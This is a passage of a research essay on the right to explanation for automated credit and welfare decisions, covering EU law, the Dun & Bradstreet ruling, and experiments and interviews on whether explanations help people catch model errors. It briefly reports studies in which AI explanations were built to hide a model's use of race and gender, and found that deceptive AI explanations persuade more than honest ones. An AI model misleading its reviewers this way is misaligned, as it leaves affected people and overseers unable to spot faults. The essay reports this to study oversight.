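The short wording leaves open how much a bank has to reveal. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual written for Austria's consumer ministry, gives consumers and their advisers the most generous reading. It says they should expect the main reasons for the decision, the personal data the system used, the weight of each criterion, a rough account of how the system works, and how far a human could and did intervene. It also says the bank should answer free of charge within a month, and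 give its reasons if it thinks the right does not apply. The manual includes a plainly worded template letter for requesting most of this.

An answer that complete would pass most of the tests for a useful document. The applicant could check the recorded income against her payslips and see that the criteria left out her rent. But she would not learn what the model would decide with a corrected figure, or what other models would have decided.

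But the manual is an interpretation of the Act, which does not spell out these items. The month, for example, comes from an analogy with data protection law, since Article 86 sets no deadline. The Research Institute does not seem entirely sure of its own list either. The body of the manual says companies must report how far people took part in the decision, but the notes to the model letter treat questions about human review as optional. A bank that wanted to say little could answer that its system calculated a score, that the score was too low, and that credit history was the main factor. That would tell the applicant roughly what the American refusal letter told her.

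BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, warns that without official guidelines the right to explanation could become "a purely formal obligation". BEUC wants explanations to help people complain under Article 85, for instance by revealing that nobody effectively supervised the system or that it used biased data. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons quickly whenever they turn down a request.

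BEUC is right that a complaint is hard to write without evidence, but it reads a lot into the text. A bank that disclosed poor supervision would be reporting its own breach, and it may know nothing about biased training data because the provider holds that information. BEUC accepts that new legislation may be necessary if guidelines fail. Six months later, the Omnibus extended the Commission's list of required guidelines but did not add Article 86.

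It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The Austrian manual gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but it predates the Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) and the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus kept that general date except for provisions with dates of their own. The lawmakers postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face the right has applied since that date.

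A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until 2 December 2027, so nobody can demand an explanation under Article 86 before then. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes credit scoring high-risk, has been postponed. An applicant could answer that Annex III names credit scoring and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The amended text does not settle the matter, but the bank's argument seems stronger because the Act has no other definition of "high-risk".

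The exemption for older systems could be worse for her. It limits when "this Regulation" as a whole applies to operators of those systems, and the Act defines operators to include deployers. Read literally, the exemption would let a private bank with an unchanged system refuse Article 86 requests even after December 2027. A court might prefer a narrower reading, but for now she would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

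### Data protection law and the phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives her stronger rights today. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them, which is how she would discover that her income was recorded wrongly. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have serious effects. If a company is allowed to make such a decision because a contract requires it or she has consented, she can insist on human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

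A credit agency cannot avoid these duties because the bank makes the final decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under an earlier ruling about the German agency SCHUFA, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If a loan officer genuinely weighs the score against other evidence, these GDPR rights may not apply, and Article 86 of the AI Act would then be most useful. The boundary between the two laws is still disputed, so the Austrian manual advises people to invoke both in the same request.

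The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading judgment on what counts as meaningful information. It concerns CK, the Austrian customer whom a phone company refused a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, but its assessment had led to the refusal, a contradiction she could see without any expertise.

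CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain itself. The agency went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019, but it still sent her nothing more. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city decided that the agency had already done enough, so she sued again.

The Vienna court hearing that second case appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert said it should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different people would get the same value. To let her verify this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court worried that, without some means of checking, any company could give a false explanation undetected.

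The Court of Justice instead started from the purpose of the information, which is to let people use their right to contest. The agency therefore had to give CK a concise account of what it had actually done with her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be intelligible enough. The system's complexity did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The agency also had to explain why its real assessment differed from the one it had described to her.

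The judgment protects people from a company that answers a question with pages of algebra. It may also disadvantage them, because it gives a company grounds to argue that it owes only a plain summary, when an adviser with a statistician could do a great deal with the formula. Ideally, a person contesting a score would receive both the summary to read herself and the formula to pass on to an adviser.

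The Court also did not give CK the list of other people's scores. Like trade secrets, other people's data must go to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and may order full or partial disclosure. Secrecy may limit what a person receives, but it cannot justify withholding all information. National law cannot decide the outcome in advance, so the Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

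An official who sees the formula and the comparison scores can check whether the company's explanation is true, which CK could not have done from a summary. The AI Act gives affected people no equivalent check. Article 78 requires authorities to protect a provider's secrets but includes no procedure for weighing that secrecy against an applicant's need to see the file.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK won the judgment she was trying to enforce. The court in Vienna then had to decide what the agency still had to tell her.

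## Do explanations help people notice that a model is wrong?

The Court of Justice expected a concise, intelligible explanation to help CK contest her credit score, but experiments on whether explanations help people find mistakes give mostly discouraging results. People who see an explanation often accept a wrong answer at least as readily as people who see none. People do better when they can check the answer themselves.

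### Four different measures

Suppose a bank gives half of its refused applicants an explanation and the other half only the decision. A researcher could test whether those given an explanation are better at predicting how the system would score somebody else, which measures comprehension. The researcher could also ask people in both groups how much they trust the system or how fair they think the decision was, or count how many notice when the system has made a mistake.

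An explanation can improve people's understanding of a model, their trust in it, their sense that it is fair, or their ability to notice its errors. Only the last bears directly on contesting, because a challenge has to name a fault. An applicant can fully understand a scorecard and still fail to notice that the bank entered the wrong income. If an explanation makes her trust the bank more, that is good when the refusal was right and bad when it was wrong, so a trust score alone doesn't show whether the explanation helped her. The same is true of fairness ratings.

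How much people trust a system often doesn't match how well it works. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations of a trustworthy software agent and found that people trusted it less with full explanations than with none. In an image-recognition experiment, *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A poor explanation can therefore make a good system look bad, which in a dispute would produce false alarms.

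### Too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is an early and unusually large test of whether people notice a model's errors. Across four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Within each experiment, everybody saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some people saw how the model worked. The simplest version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000.

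This formula overprices apartments that have more bathrooms than anybody needs. It gives a price of about $1.5 million for an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The researchers wanted to know who would lower that price.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the simple formula best predicted the model's output. But people who saw a formula corrected the $1.5 million less than people who did not. The gap was small. The published statistics imply about $37,000, or 2% of the model's price. It appeared again, at about 4%, when 750 new people saw prices a tenth as high. There was no significant gap for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced by about half a million dollars. People who had no model came closest to that apartment's true price.

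In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who didn't. In the fourth, with 800 people, some saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again did worse than those who didn't, but with it the two groups did not differ significantly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the apartment itself.

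A loan officer who reads the file before looking at the score may therefore catch more mistakes than one who starts with the scorecard. But in these experiments, seeing the formula never made people better at catching the model's mistakes, and at best it did no harm.

### Accepting bad advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. An AI system suggested each answer and showed its confidence. The system was about as accurate as the participants. Some participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the suggested answer. For the reviews, the largest bonuses went to people who were more accurate than the system, so copying its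 answers could not earn those bonuses.

On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the system got 84%. When people saw the system's suggested answer and its confidence, they got 89%. When they also saw an explanation of that answer, they got 88%. The explanation made people readier to agree with the system, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out in the average. The LSAT questions showed the same pattern.

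In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both answers reduced the harm when the system was wrong, but people did worse when it was right. Refusal letters give reasons only for refusing, so they resemble the more persuasive, one-sided explanations.

On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw highlights chosen by a human expert found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. Even so, the expert's highlights did not make people significantly more accurate.

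An explanation may persuade people even if it has no content. For *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) had 30 people use a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as a request for personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other two groups did. Empty and real explanations also produced similar ratings of trust.

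Each group had only ten people, so the difference could be chance. The salad was also not strictly a mistake, since the mother would eat it if her diet depended on it. But the result fits an older experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go first at a photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when given a real reason, and 93% agreed when given the empty reason that the researcher had to make copies. Eiband and colleagues suggest that future experiments compare real explanations with empty ones to test whether the content matters.

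### An accurate explanation that hides the fault

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts a model for bail decisions should and should not use. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender and to consider past jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, and three simplified explanations of it. Each explanation matched at least 97% of the model's predictions. The researchers showed 41 of the students either the model or one explanation, about ten per group, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

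| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9% |
| An explanation that included race, gender and criminal history | 10% |
| An explanation that left out all of these | 70% |
| An explanation that included criminal history but not race or gender | 88% |

An explanation can match a model's predictions and still misstate what they are based on, because different facts about people often go together. Suppose everyone north of a river belongs to one ethnic group and everyone south of it to another. An explanation that mentions only address would then correctly predict every decision of a model that refuses people by ethnicity. Researchers call this agreement "fidelity", and many explanation methods are designed to maximise it. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can leave out a forbidden feature such as ethnicity,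 which may be the one fact an applicant needs for a discrimination claim.

The students answered a question about trust, but their answers are also some evidence about detection, because the researchers knew that the model was at fault. However, no group saw a sound model, so a student who distrusted every model would have seemed to detect the fault. Six other students could explore different explanations of the model, for instance by asking how it treated people of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are weak evidence, but the result supports query access, since it's harder for a developer to hide a feature when the reader chooses the questions.

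*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that a deceptive system's explanations can strengthen people's belief in misinformation.

### Explanations that feel fair

Applicants may also judge a bank by whether it seems to have treated them fairly. For *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) had 267 people read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had refused a loan. The descriptions varied in whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases where the system had low confidence, and whether Kim could appeal. The explanation showed how much each piece of information counted and what changes would have got the loan approved.

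People who read the explanation rated the information Kim received as much fairer. The explanation accounted for 22% of the variation in ratings that the study's other factors did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.22). The chance to appeal made the procedure seem fairer (partial eta squared = 0.14), while human review had no detectable effect. Ratings of the procedure predicted people's overall sense of fairness more strongly than ratings of the information did.

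The researchers found no sign that the appeal's effect depended on whether Kim had an explanation to base it on. In a real dispute, having an explanation could decide whether the appeal had any chance, but the participants were rating the process, not looking for a mistake in it. So a bank could make its refusals seem fairer by adding an explanation and an appeals page, without making a wrong refusal any easier to overturn.

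A later experiment was more favourable to human review. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Participants saw a human working with AI as more capable and more benevolent than AI alone, and those who thought the decision-maker capable also tended to think the process fair. Neither experiment tested whether human reviewers catch errors.

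In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) argues that researchers should study explanations in relation to people's right to contest, rather than in isolation. She also wants explanations to cover why an organisation developed and deployed the system.

### Explanations written by language models

In 2020, Bansal and colleagues found no automatic method that wrote reasonable explanations for LSAT questions, so they adapted explanations from a textbook. Language models can now write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, right or wrong.

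In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in some AI-written explanations. Each of 800 people read one chain of reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. The flawed chains left out a necessary step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail. The researchers asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error.

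| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% (false alarms) |
| With a missing step | 39.4% |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% |
| With an invented detail | 66.3% |

Readers were therefore fairly good at spotting errors in the text but poor at noticing when something was missing. This is a problem for documentation, because a bank can hide a weakness by not mentioning it. Missing steps were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in reasoning that models had produced naturally.

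Confident phrases such as "it is evident that" cut the odds of people reporting an error by about 40% compared with a neutral tone, while agreement and trust stayed about the same. Trust closely followed agreement with the verdict, and people who agreed were less likely to report an error in the reasoning.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence in favour of explanations. Participants answered ten LSAT questions with help from a model that was wrong on four of them. When the model was wrong, participants chose the right answer 27.5% of the time if they saw only the model's answer, and 47.5% of the time if they also saw an explanation written by a language model. With explanations, they also accepted more of the model's correct answers, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above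 the model's own 60%.

The benefit did not appear with visual puzzles. People who saw explanations written by a language model recovered from 16.2% of wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probability of each answer, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. In a separate study, 27 people solved puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the model's answer and was 49% after they saw an explanation, though the explanation made them more confident.

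Each of these groups had only 20 people for the LSAT questions and the main puzzle study. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from errors on the LSAT, so the evidence on recovery is less certain than that on accuracy. Even the best group missed more than half of the model's mistakes.

The newer experiments show that explanations do not always make people accept more wrong answers, and that a good explanation can help people recover from a model's mistakes in written reasoning. However, language models also make it easy to produce fluent, confident explanations that discourage scrutiny.

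### When explanations help

The LSAT result makes sense if readers need something to check an explanation against. They can check an argument about a written logic question by rereading the question. To check a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle, they have to work out the pattern again, which most people in that study could not do without help.

Bansal and colleagues found a similar exception on book reviews. When the system was wrong about a review, explaining its answer improved people's performance by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. People could easily spot most of the system's mistakes by reading the review. The researchers suspect that people relied on the system less after seeing a few obvious mistakes.

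Fact-checking explanations can give readers evidence to check. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that picked out the relevant parts of a source and described how they supported the system's verdict. People who saw these explanations accepted wrong advice no more often than people who saw none. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that seems to describe the same experiment, adds that people often used the evidence to catch persuasive but misleading explanations. *Show me the evidence* also warns that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, so readers may need the whole source as well as the extract.

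By this standard, the loan applicant can check her recorded income but not the bank's estimate of her chance of repaying, so a clear explanation of that estimate may only make it more believable.

Unlike the applicant, most of the people in these experiments were using a system's advice to make a decision, much as a loan officer does, and had no stake in a particular answer. The applicant already disagrees with the refusal and knows facts about herself that the bank does not. If people look harder for errors in verdicts they dislike, as Park and colleagues' results suggest, she is less likely than the officer to accept a bad explanation. She is probably also more likely to challenge a correct refusal. Experiments on advice are therefore better evidence about caseworkers and loan officers than about the people whose cases they decide.

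### Planting errors on purpose

To find out which documents help people catch mistakes, researchers could build an imitation lender and prepare ten refusals, six of them correct. The other four would each contain one planted fault:

- an income with two digits swapped
- a nine-year-old account that the system counts as new
- a missed payment that belongs to somebody else
- a deduction for the applicant's postcode, which the lender's own policy forbids

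Suppose 400 people without technical training all get the same ten applicants' payslips and bank statements, but each group of 100 gets a different document from the lender. They either accept each refusal or challenge it and say what is wrong. A challenge is correct only if it names the planted fault, and any challenge to a sound refusal is a false alarm. Participants don't know how many faults there are. They earn money for correct challenges and lose some for false alarms, so challenging every refusal is unprofitable.

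The results might look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Document | Faulty refusals challenged | Faulty refusals challenged for the right reason | Sound refusals challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal letter | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Fluent explanation of the score | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Model card with many warnings | 70% | 15% | 70% |
| Applicant's stored data and the scoring rules in plain words | 60% | 50% | 15% |

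People with the refusal letter challenge sound and faulty refusals equally often, so they are mostly guessing. People with the model card challenge the most faulty refusals, but they challenge just as many sound ones. The card's warnings make them suspicious without showing them where to look for errors. A researcher who counted only challenges to faulty refusals would therefore wrongly conclude that the model card works best.

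The results also show that the lender's workload would depend on the document. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 real refusals are faulty. With the stored data and rules, the lender would receive 195 challenges, and 50 of them, about one in four, would identify a real fault. The letter would produce 300 challenges, only ten of them correct. The fluent explanation would produce 105, with five correct. A lender that judged its documents by how few complaints they produced would choose the fluent explanation, even though it exposes the fewest faults.

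Researchers could repeat the test with welfare advisers or caseworkers, who might use the same documents better. They could also adapt it to frontier models by writing a mock system card containing a safety claim and attaching an incident report that contradicts it.

Nobody appears to have published a test like this. Park and colleagues come close because they planted errors and counted false alarms, but they put the errors in the explanations, not in a system that readers had to judge through its documents. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure with a biased AI. With explanations, the biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. But these readers were experts, and the study tested explanations of single cases. *Understanding the Effect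 of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) varied a model's stated accuracy, which model cards contain, but measured how much laypeople trusted the model. The test described here would need about 400 readers, half as many as Park and colleagues recruited.

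## What do affected people and their advisers ask to see?

Anyone running the planted-error test must first choose which documents to compare. Several research teams have asked people who might need to contest a decision, or who help others do so, what they would want to know. Most wanted the reason for the decision in their own case and the evidence behind it, then help with the procedure. Questions about the model came mainly from people who already knew something about AI or whom the researchers had prompted.

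### A warning about a holiday rental

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had let their homes to tourists. The interviews used a scenario based on a system that Amsterdam proposed in 2019 and had still not deployed in January 2024. When a neighbour or rental platform reported an address, a model would estimate the probability of an illegal rental from data about the residents, the building and earlier cases. Civil servants would then decide whether to investigate.

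The participants' properties were in six countries, mostly the Netherlands and Spain. The researchers chose 21 people, seven each with low, medium and high knowledge of AI. In online interviews lasting about an hour, each person read three texts. The first was a news item about the system. The second was a letter from their own city, saying they had let their home illegally and could face a penalty of up to €21,750. It gave them six weeks to object by phone. The third was an information sheet on the system's purpose, data and type of model, with a list of the features that had raised their score. The sheet came last so the researchers could see whether it changed what people wanted to contest.

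Everyone first asked why the system had flagged them. The sheet gave the reasons as numbers, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous. "Don't give me these numbers," said one participant, who wanted to know what they had done wrong. Many also wanted to see the policy behind the warning to check whether they had broken it.

What participants would contest depended on their situation. An owner with a licence can send the city a copy. An owner who has never rented out the home has to prove that no rental took place, and some participants started to question the system itself only in this situation. People seem to question the model when they have no better evidence.

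Participants who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they did not see how they would use the information. Those who knew more also wanted details of the data so they could raise concerns about bias or privacy, though some doubted that this would help them. Only people with experience of AI fairness wanted to dispute the weights or how the city had developed the model. These are tendencies among 21 participants, only two of whom worked on AI fairness.

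The numbers may still be useful to an adviser. Of the factors listed, whether the report was anonymous had the second-largest effect, well ahead of the home's floor area or number of rooms. The adviser could ask the city why an anonymous tip should count for so much, and the owner would understand the question once shown the right line.

Other parts of the sheet offered only reassurance. According to the sheet, the city had used good-quality data without biases, and the model could "approximate reality quite well", but no error rate was given. One participant assumed that the city was taking care of data quality. The researchers had summarised the sheet from Amsterdam's public register of algorithms, so residents could have read much the same claims there.

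Participants had firmer views about procedure. They generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen and could deal with unusual cases, and many thought the reviewer should also be an expert in AI. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions for them and might know of similar cases. They thought contesting the system itself would be more realistic as a group. One said they might form a consortium to discredit the system if more people received the letter, but would not try it alone. Some suggested that people the system had wrongly flagged could compare cases and look for repeated errors.

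They also thought it unfair to have to correct the city's mistakes at all, and a few wanted compensation for their time. One proposed that the city discuss its suspicions with the owner before sending any warning, and stop the system from flagging the same person again after a false alarm. Another said the city should take responsibility even if it had bought the system from a company, since residents would not know about the contract.

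### Questions before a vote

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, let participants decide what to ask. They recruited 24 people in Austria with little or no experience of AI and told them they would vote on whether to adopt a system. Twelve participants, half of them employment counsellors and half current or former jobseekers, considered the AMS algorithm, which a company developed for Austria's public employment service to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. The service never put it into use. The other twelve, mostly retirees, considered a wristband that detects falls.

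Each person could question a researcher for 30 minutes. Halfway through, the researcher handed over a list of questions that an earlier team had collected from AI developers and designers.

| Subject | Questions asked | What people wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| The system's workings | 187 | Which facts it considers, what it can do, what mistakes it makes |
| Use in practice | 89 | How people operate it, how it fits into an organisation, what it costs |
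| Purpose and background | 69 | Why anyone wants it, who develops it, what will follow |
| Data | 43 | Where the data come from, whether they are correct and safe |

The totals overstate people's spontaneous interest in the model. Participants asked many of their questions about the system's workings, and most of those about data, only after seeing the developers' list of questions. Nobody asked how reliable the predictions were before seeing it. But people asked unprompted which facts the employment system considered, and some asked about its errors and limits. None of their questions about purpose, responsibility or practical use was on that list, so documents that answer only what developers ask would leave them out.

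A few questions were about how to challenge the system. One counsellor asked about "options for correction". A jobseeker wanted to see the results of any analysis of them and asked whether there was a right of appeal. Only four questions in the study were about who was responsible for the system.

The answers made nine people more confident in their vote, but only four felt they understood the system better, and six felt they understood it less. Feeling less sure can be a good sign, as it was for one counsellor who was convinced at first but decided after asking questions that the system was not ready. Others knew they were missing something but could not say what, or wanted to know how the researcher would have voted.

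These participants were deciding whether to adopt a system, and nobody had refused them anything. Thirty of the questions were about using the wristband, such as whether they could shower with it. Someone contesting a benefit decision would probably ask more about her own file and about appeals.

*Better Together?* (2026), as summarised on Schmude's *publications* page, compared eight focus groups with 12 individuals. The groups could make sense of explanations together but depended heavily on social dynamics. Individuals concentrated better but had nobody to discuss the explanations with. A group of people with the same warning letter might therefore notice more than any one of them would alone, or might just follow its most confident member.

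### An interface for social counsellors

An adviser who handles many cases can learn how a system works and reuse that knowledge. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (Schmude, Pahr and colleagues, 2026), social counsellors helped design an interface for understanding and contesting the output of a system that detects welfare fraud.

The researchers first studied what information the counsellors needed and turned those needs into requirements. They then designed and evaluated a rough mock-up of an interface, followed by a version closer to a finished product. The counsellors gave priority to information about the procedure and to interactive tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand, and sensitive to how the information might affect a client emotionally. A counsellor may, for example, have to tell a frightened client which facts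 made the agency suspect fraud.

The evaluation suggested that explanations can help counsellors find reasons to contest a decision and talk to clients about it. Conversational explanations let counsellors ask about whatever they needed. *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI* (Schmude, 2025) describes an earlier study in which 30 people in Vienna learned about the AMS algorithm in different ways. Participants welcomed the chance to talk it through, while written explanations led to problems such as forgetting the information or being unable to apply it.

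Giving such tools to counsellors would also fit Stewart's proposal to let only licensed representatives query fraud-detection systems. A counsellor could test whether a client's change of address had raised the score without revealing to the public how to evade the system.

These findings are about how well an interface suits counsellors' work, not how many wrongly accused clients it would clear. An agency would still have to consider the objections. Schmude and colleagues conclude that human intervention remains crucial, and Schmude warns that contesting can overload public bodies with administrative work. If an agency made challenges easier without adding reviewers, the only effect might be that its clients wait longer.

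### Help with applications and appeals

*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) is a study of how people deal with real refusals of public services. The researchers spoke to 29 people about land deeds near Chennai, in southern India, and to 15 about public housing and rent vouchers near Boston, including applicants, officials, lawyers, and staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs). These services did not use algorithms, but the researchers chose them because governments are developing algorithms for similar decisions. They wanted to know what already stops people from challenging a refusal.

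One woman near Boston won an appeal after the housing authority refused her priority status, but she still did not understand why it had refused her. Her case manager understood the reason and guided her through the appeal, which was enough for her to succeed. Even so, the woman, who had immigrated from El Salvador, said she would not appeal again because she did not want to bother anybody.

Other applicants lost their chance before anyone considered the merits of their case. The housing authority generally gave them ten days to respond and removed them from its waiting list if they missed the deadline. One woman had been checking on her application for about ten years when she found that her name was gone, and staff told her to reapply. The authority also wrote to applicants before refusing them over a criminal record, so they could explain the circumstances. Few replied, and an official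 wondered whether the letters had arrived.

Applicants could also have a good legal argument without recognising it. A tenant facing the loss of her housing might apologise and promise that it would not happen again. A lawyer would instead show that she was in treatment for anxiety and depression and that her doctor would review her medication, because the law requires housing authorities to make reasonable accommodations for disability. To make this argument, she would need to know which facts about herself mattered in law, not more about how the authority reached its decision. Knowing the state rules was useful too. A case manager described noticing that staff were demanding information from a client that those rules did not require.

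Near Chennai, the most useful document was one that the applicants' side had made. The applicants were Irula, an Indigenous people whom India officially recognises as historically marginalised. Officials might ask for a bribe to acknowledge an application, or claim they had never received it. NGO coordinators, who were Irula themselves, kept a dated copy of each application and asked the official to sign it at every follow-up meeting. If an official still did not respond, the coordinators could use a freedom-of-information request to find out where the application was.

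Sometimes applicants succeeded by acting together. A woman whose husband had disappeared could not get a widow's card because she had no death certificate. The collector, the district's top official, repeatedly refused her and others like her. After they went as a group and attracted media attention, he provided the cards right away.

Karusala and colleagues call this help "accompaniment", a term from the physician Paul Farmer. It means staying with a task until the person being helped considers it finished. The researchers conclude that contesting requires clear information, but that information alone is not enough.

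Most of the applicants in the study were found through NGOs, lawyers and case managers, so it probably overrepresents people who had help. It cannot show how many people succeed without help. Help was scarce. Most legal organisations near Boston focused on people about to lose their housing, and few assisted people whose applications had failed.

One lawyer worked with housing NGOs to build a case against an algorithm that landlords used to screen tenants. They found people the algorithm had rejected and helped them deal with the refusals. This let the investigators test which applications the algorithm accepted and whether the landlords and the screening company responded to appeals.

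Karusala and colleagues suggest that explanations of refusals include common defences, and that systems offer to have an advocate contact the applicant. They also suggest that an algorithm prompt people close to the threshold for more information before refusing them. The loan applicant could then have sent her rent receipts without having to find out that the bank's model ignored rent.

### Comparing the requests

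The studies addressed different questions, so the comparison below is rough. It includes both what people asked for and what their behavior showed they needed. An item concerns the model if it describes the system's inputs, workings or results, and the procedure if it describes the rules and people around it.

| Item | Model or procedure | Holiday rentals (Yurrita and colleagues) | Employment system and wristband (Schmude and colleagues) | Housing and land (Karusala and colleagues) |
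|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts held about the person | Model (inputs) | Everyone wanted the concrete reason for the warning | 31 questions about which facts the system considers | Applicants needed to know of a problem in time to explain it |
| The rule applied | Procedure | Many wanted the policy behind the warning | Not a separate category | Advisers checked demands against the rules and looked for legal defences |
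| Comparable cases | Model (results) | Some wanted them, to find repeated errors | Six questions about how the system would treat an example case | A lawyer collected refusals by a screening tool |
| Error rates | Model | Not a main request | 51 questions about errors, limits and reliability | Did not arise for the public services |
| The responsible official | Procedure | People wanted a human reviewer and a city that took responsibility | Four questions about responsibility | Coordinators tracked applications to individual officials |
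| Deadlines | Procedure | The letter already gave one | Not a separate category | Missing one could end an application |
| Chances of success | Procedure | People weighed an appeal's risks and benefits | Not a separate category | A case manager explained what an appeal could achieve |

The counsellors in the fraud-detection study wanted both kinds of information, since they asked about the procedure and also wanted to explore predictions.

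A bank can easily give applicants the procedural items, such as the reviewer's name and the deadline for objecting. These are not trade secrets, and disclosing them would not help anyone copy the bank's model. The bank could also publish how many appeals succeed and on what grounds. None of these studies lists this information among the requests, although someone with ten days to respond would have good reason to want it.

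### What people might not think to request

In the holiday-rental study, every participant had at least a bachelor's degree and none faced a real penalty. A few said they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview, and some raised concerns about the system only after reading the sheet. Real recipients of such a letter may therefore ask to see less than these participants did, and may never question the model.

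People can also ask for information that would not help them win a challenge. A jobseeker who learns why an agency introduced a scoring system can object to the policy, but the information would not show that her own score was wrong. Many of the homeowners liked the idea of graphics or videos explaining the decision, but experiments on error detection suggest that an explanation can make people more willing to accept a wrong answer.

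A more serious problem may be that people don't ask for information they could use. If people with no technical training don't ask about reliability until somebody hands them a list, they are very unlikely to ask how often equally accurate models would have disagreed about them. The loan applicant could use that figure to demand a review, but only if she knew it existed. Interviews are therefore a good guide to what a refusal letter should put first, but not to what a bank may leave out of its file.

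## What do freedom-of-information requests obtain, and for whom?

Under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public body should answer a request for its records within 20 working days. A requester dissatisfied with the reply can ask for an internal review and then complain to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Researchers have studied this process closely at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays British welfare benefits and uses data matching and machine learning to look for fraud and error in claims.

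### Fifty-one requests

Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, studied 51 freedom-of-information requests first sent to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) between April 2018 and December 2024. They found the requests by searching for phrases such as "fraud dwp algorithm" on WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that passes requests to public bodies and publishes the replies. They downloaded the correspondence and any documents the DWP had released, then read everything in date order alongside the official reports and news articles that requesters cited. The sample leaves out requests made by other routes.

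| First sent | Requests | Answered in full | Answered in part | Refused | Information not held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 to May 2022 | 21 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
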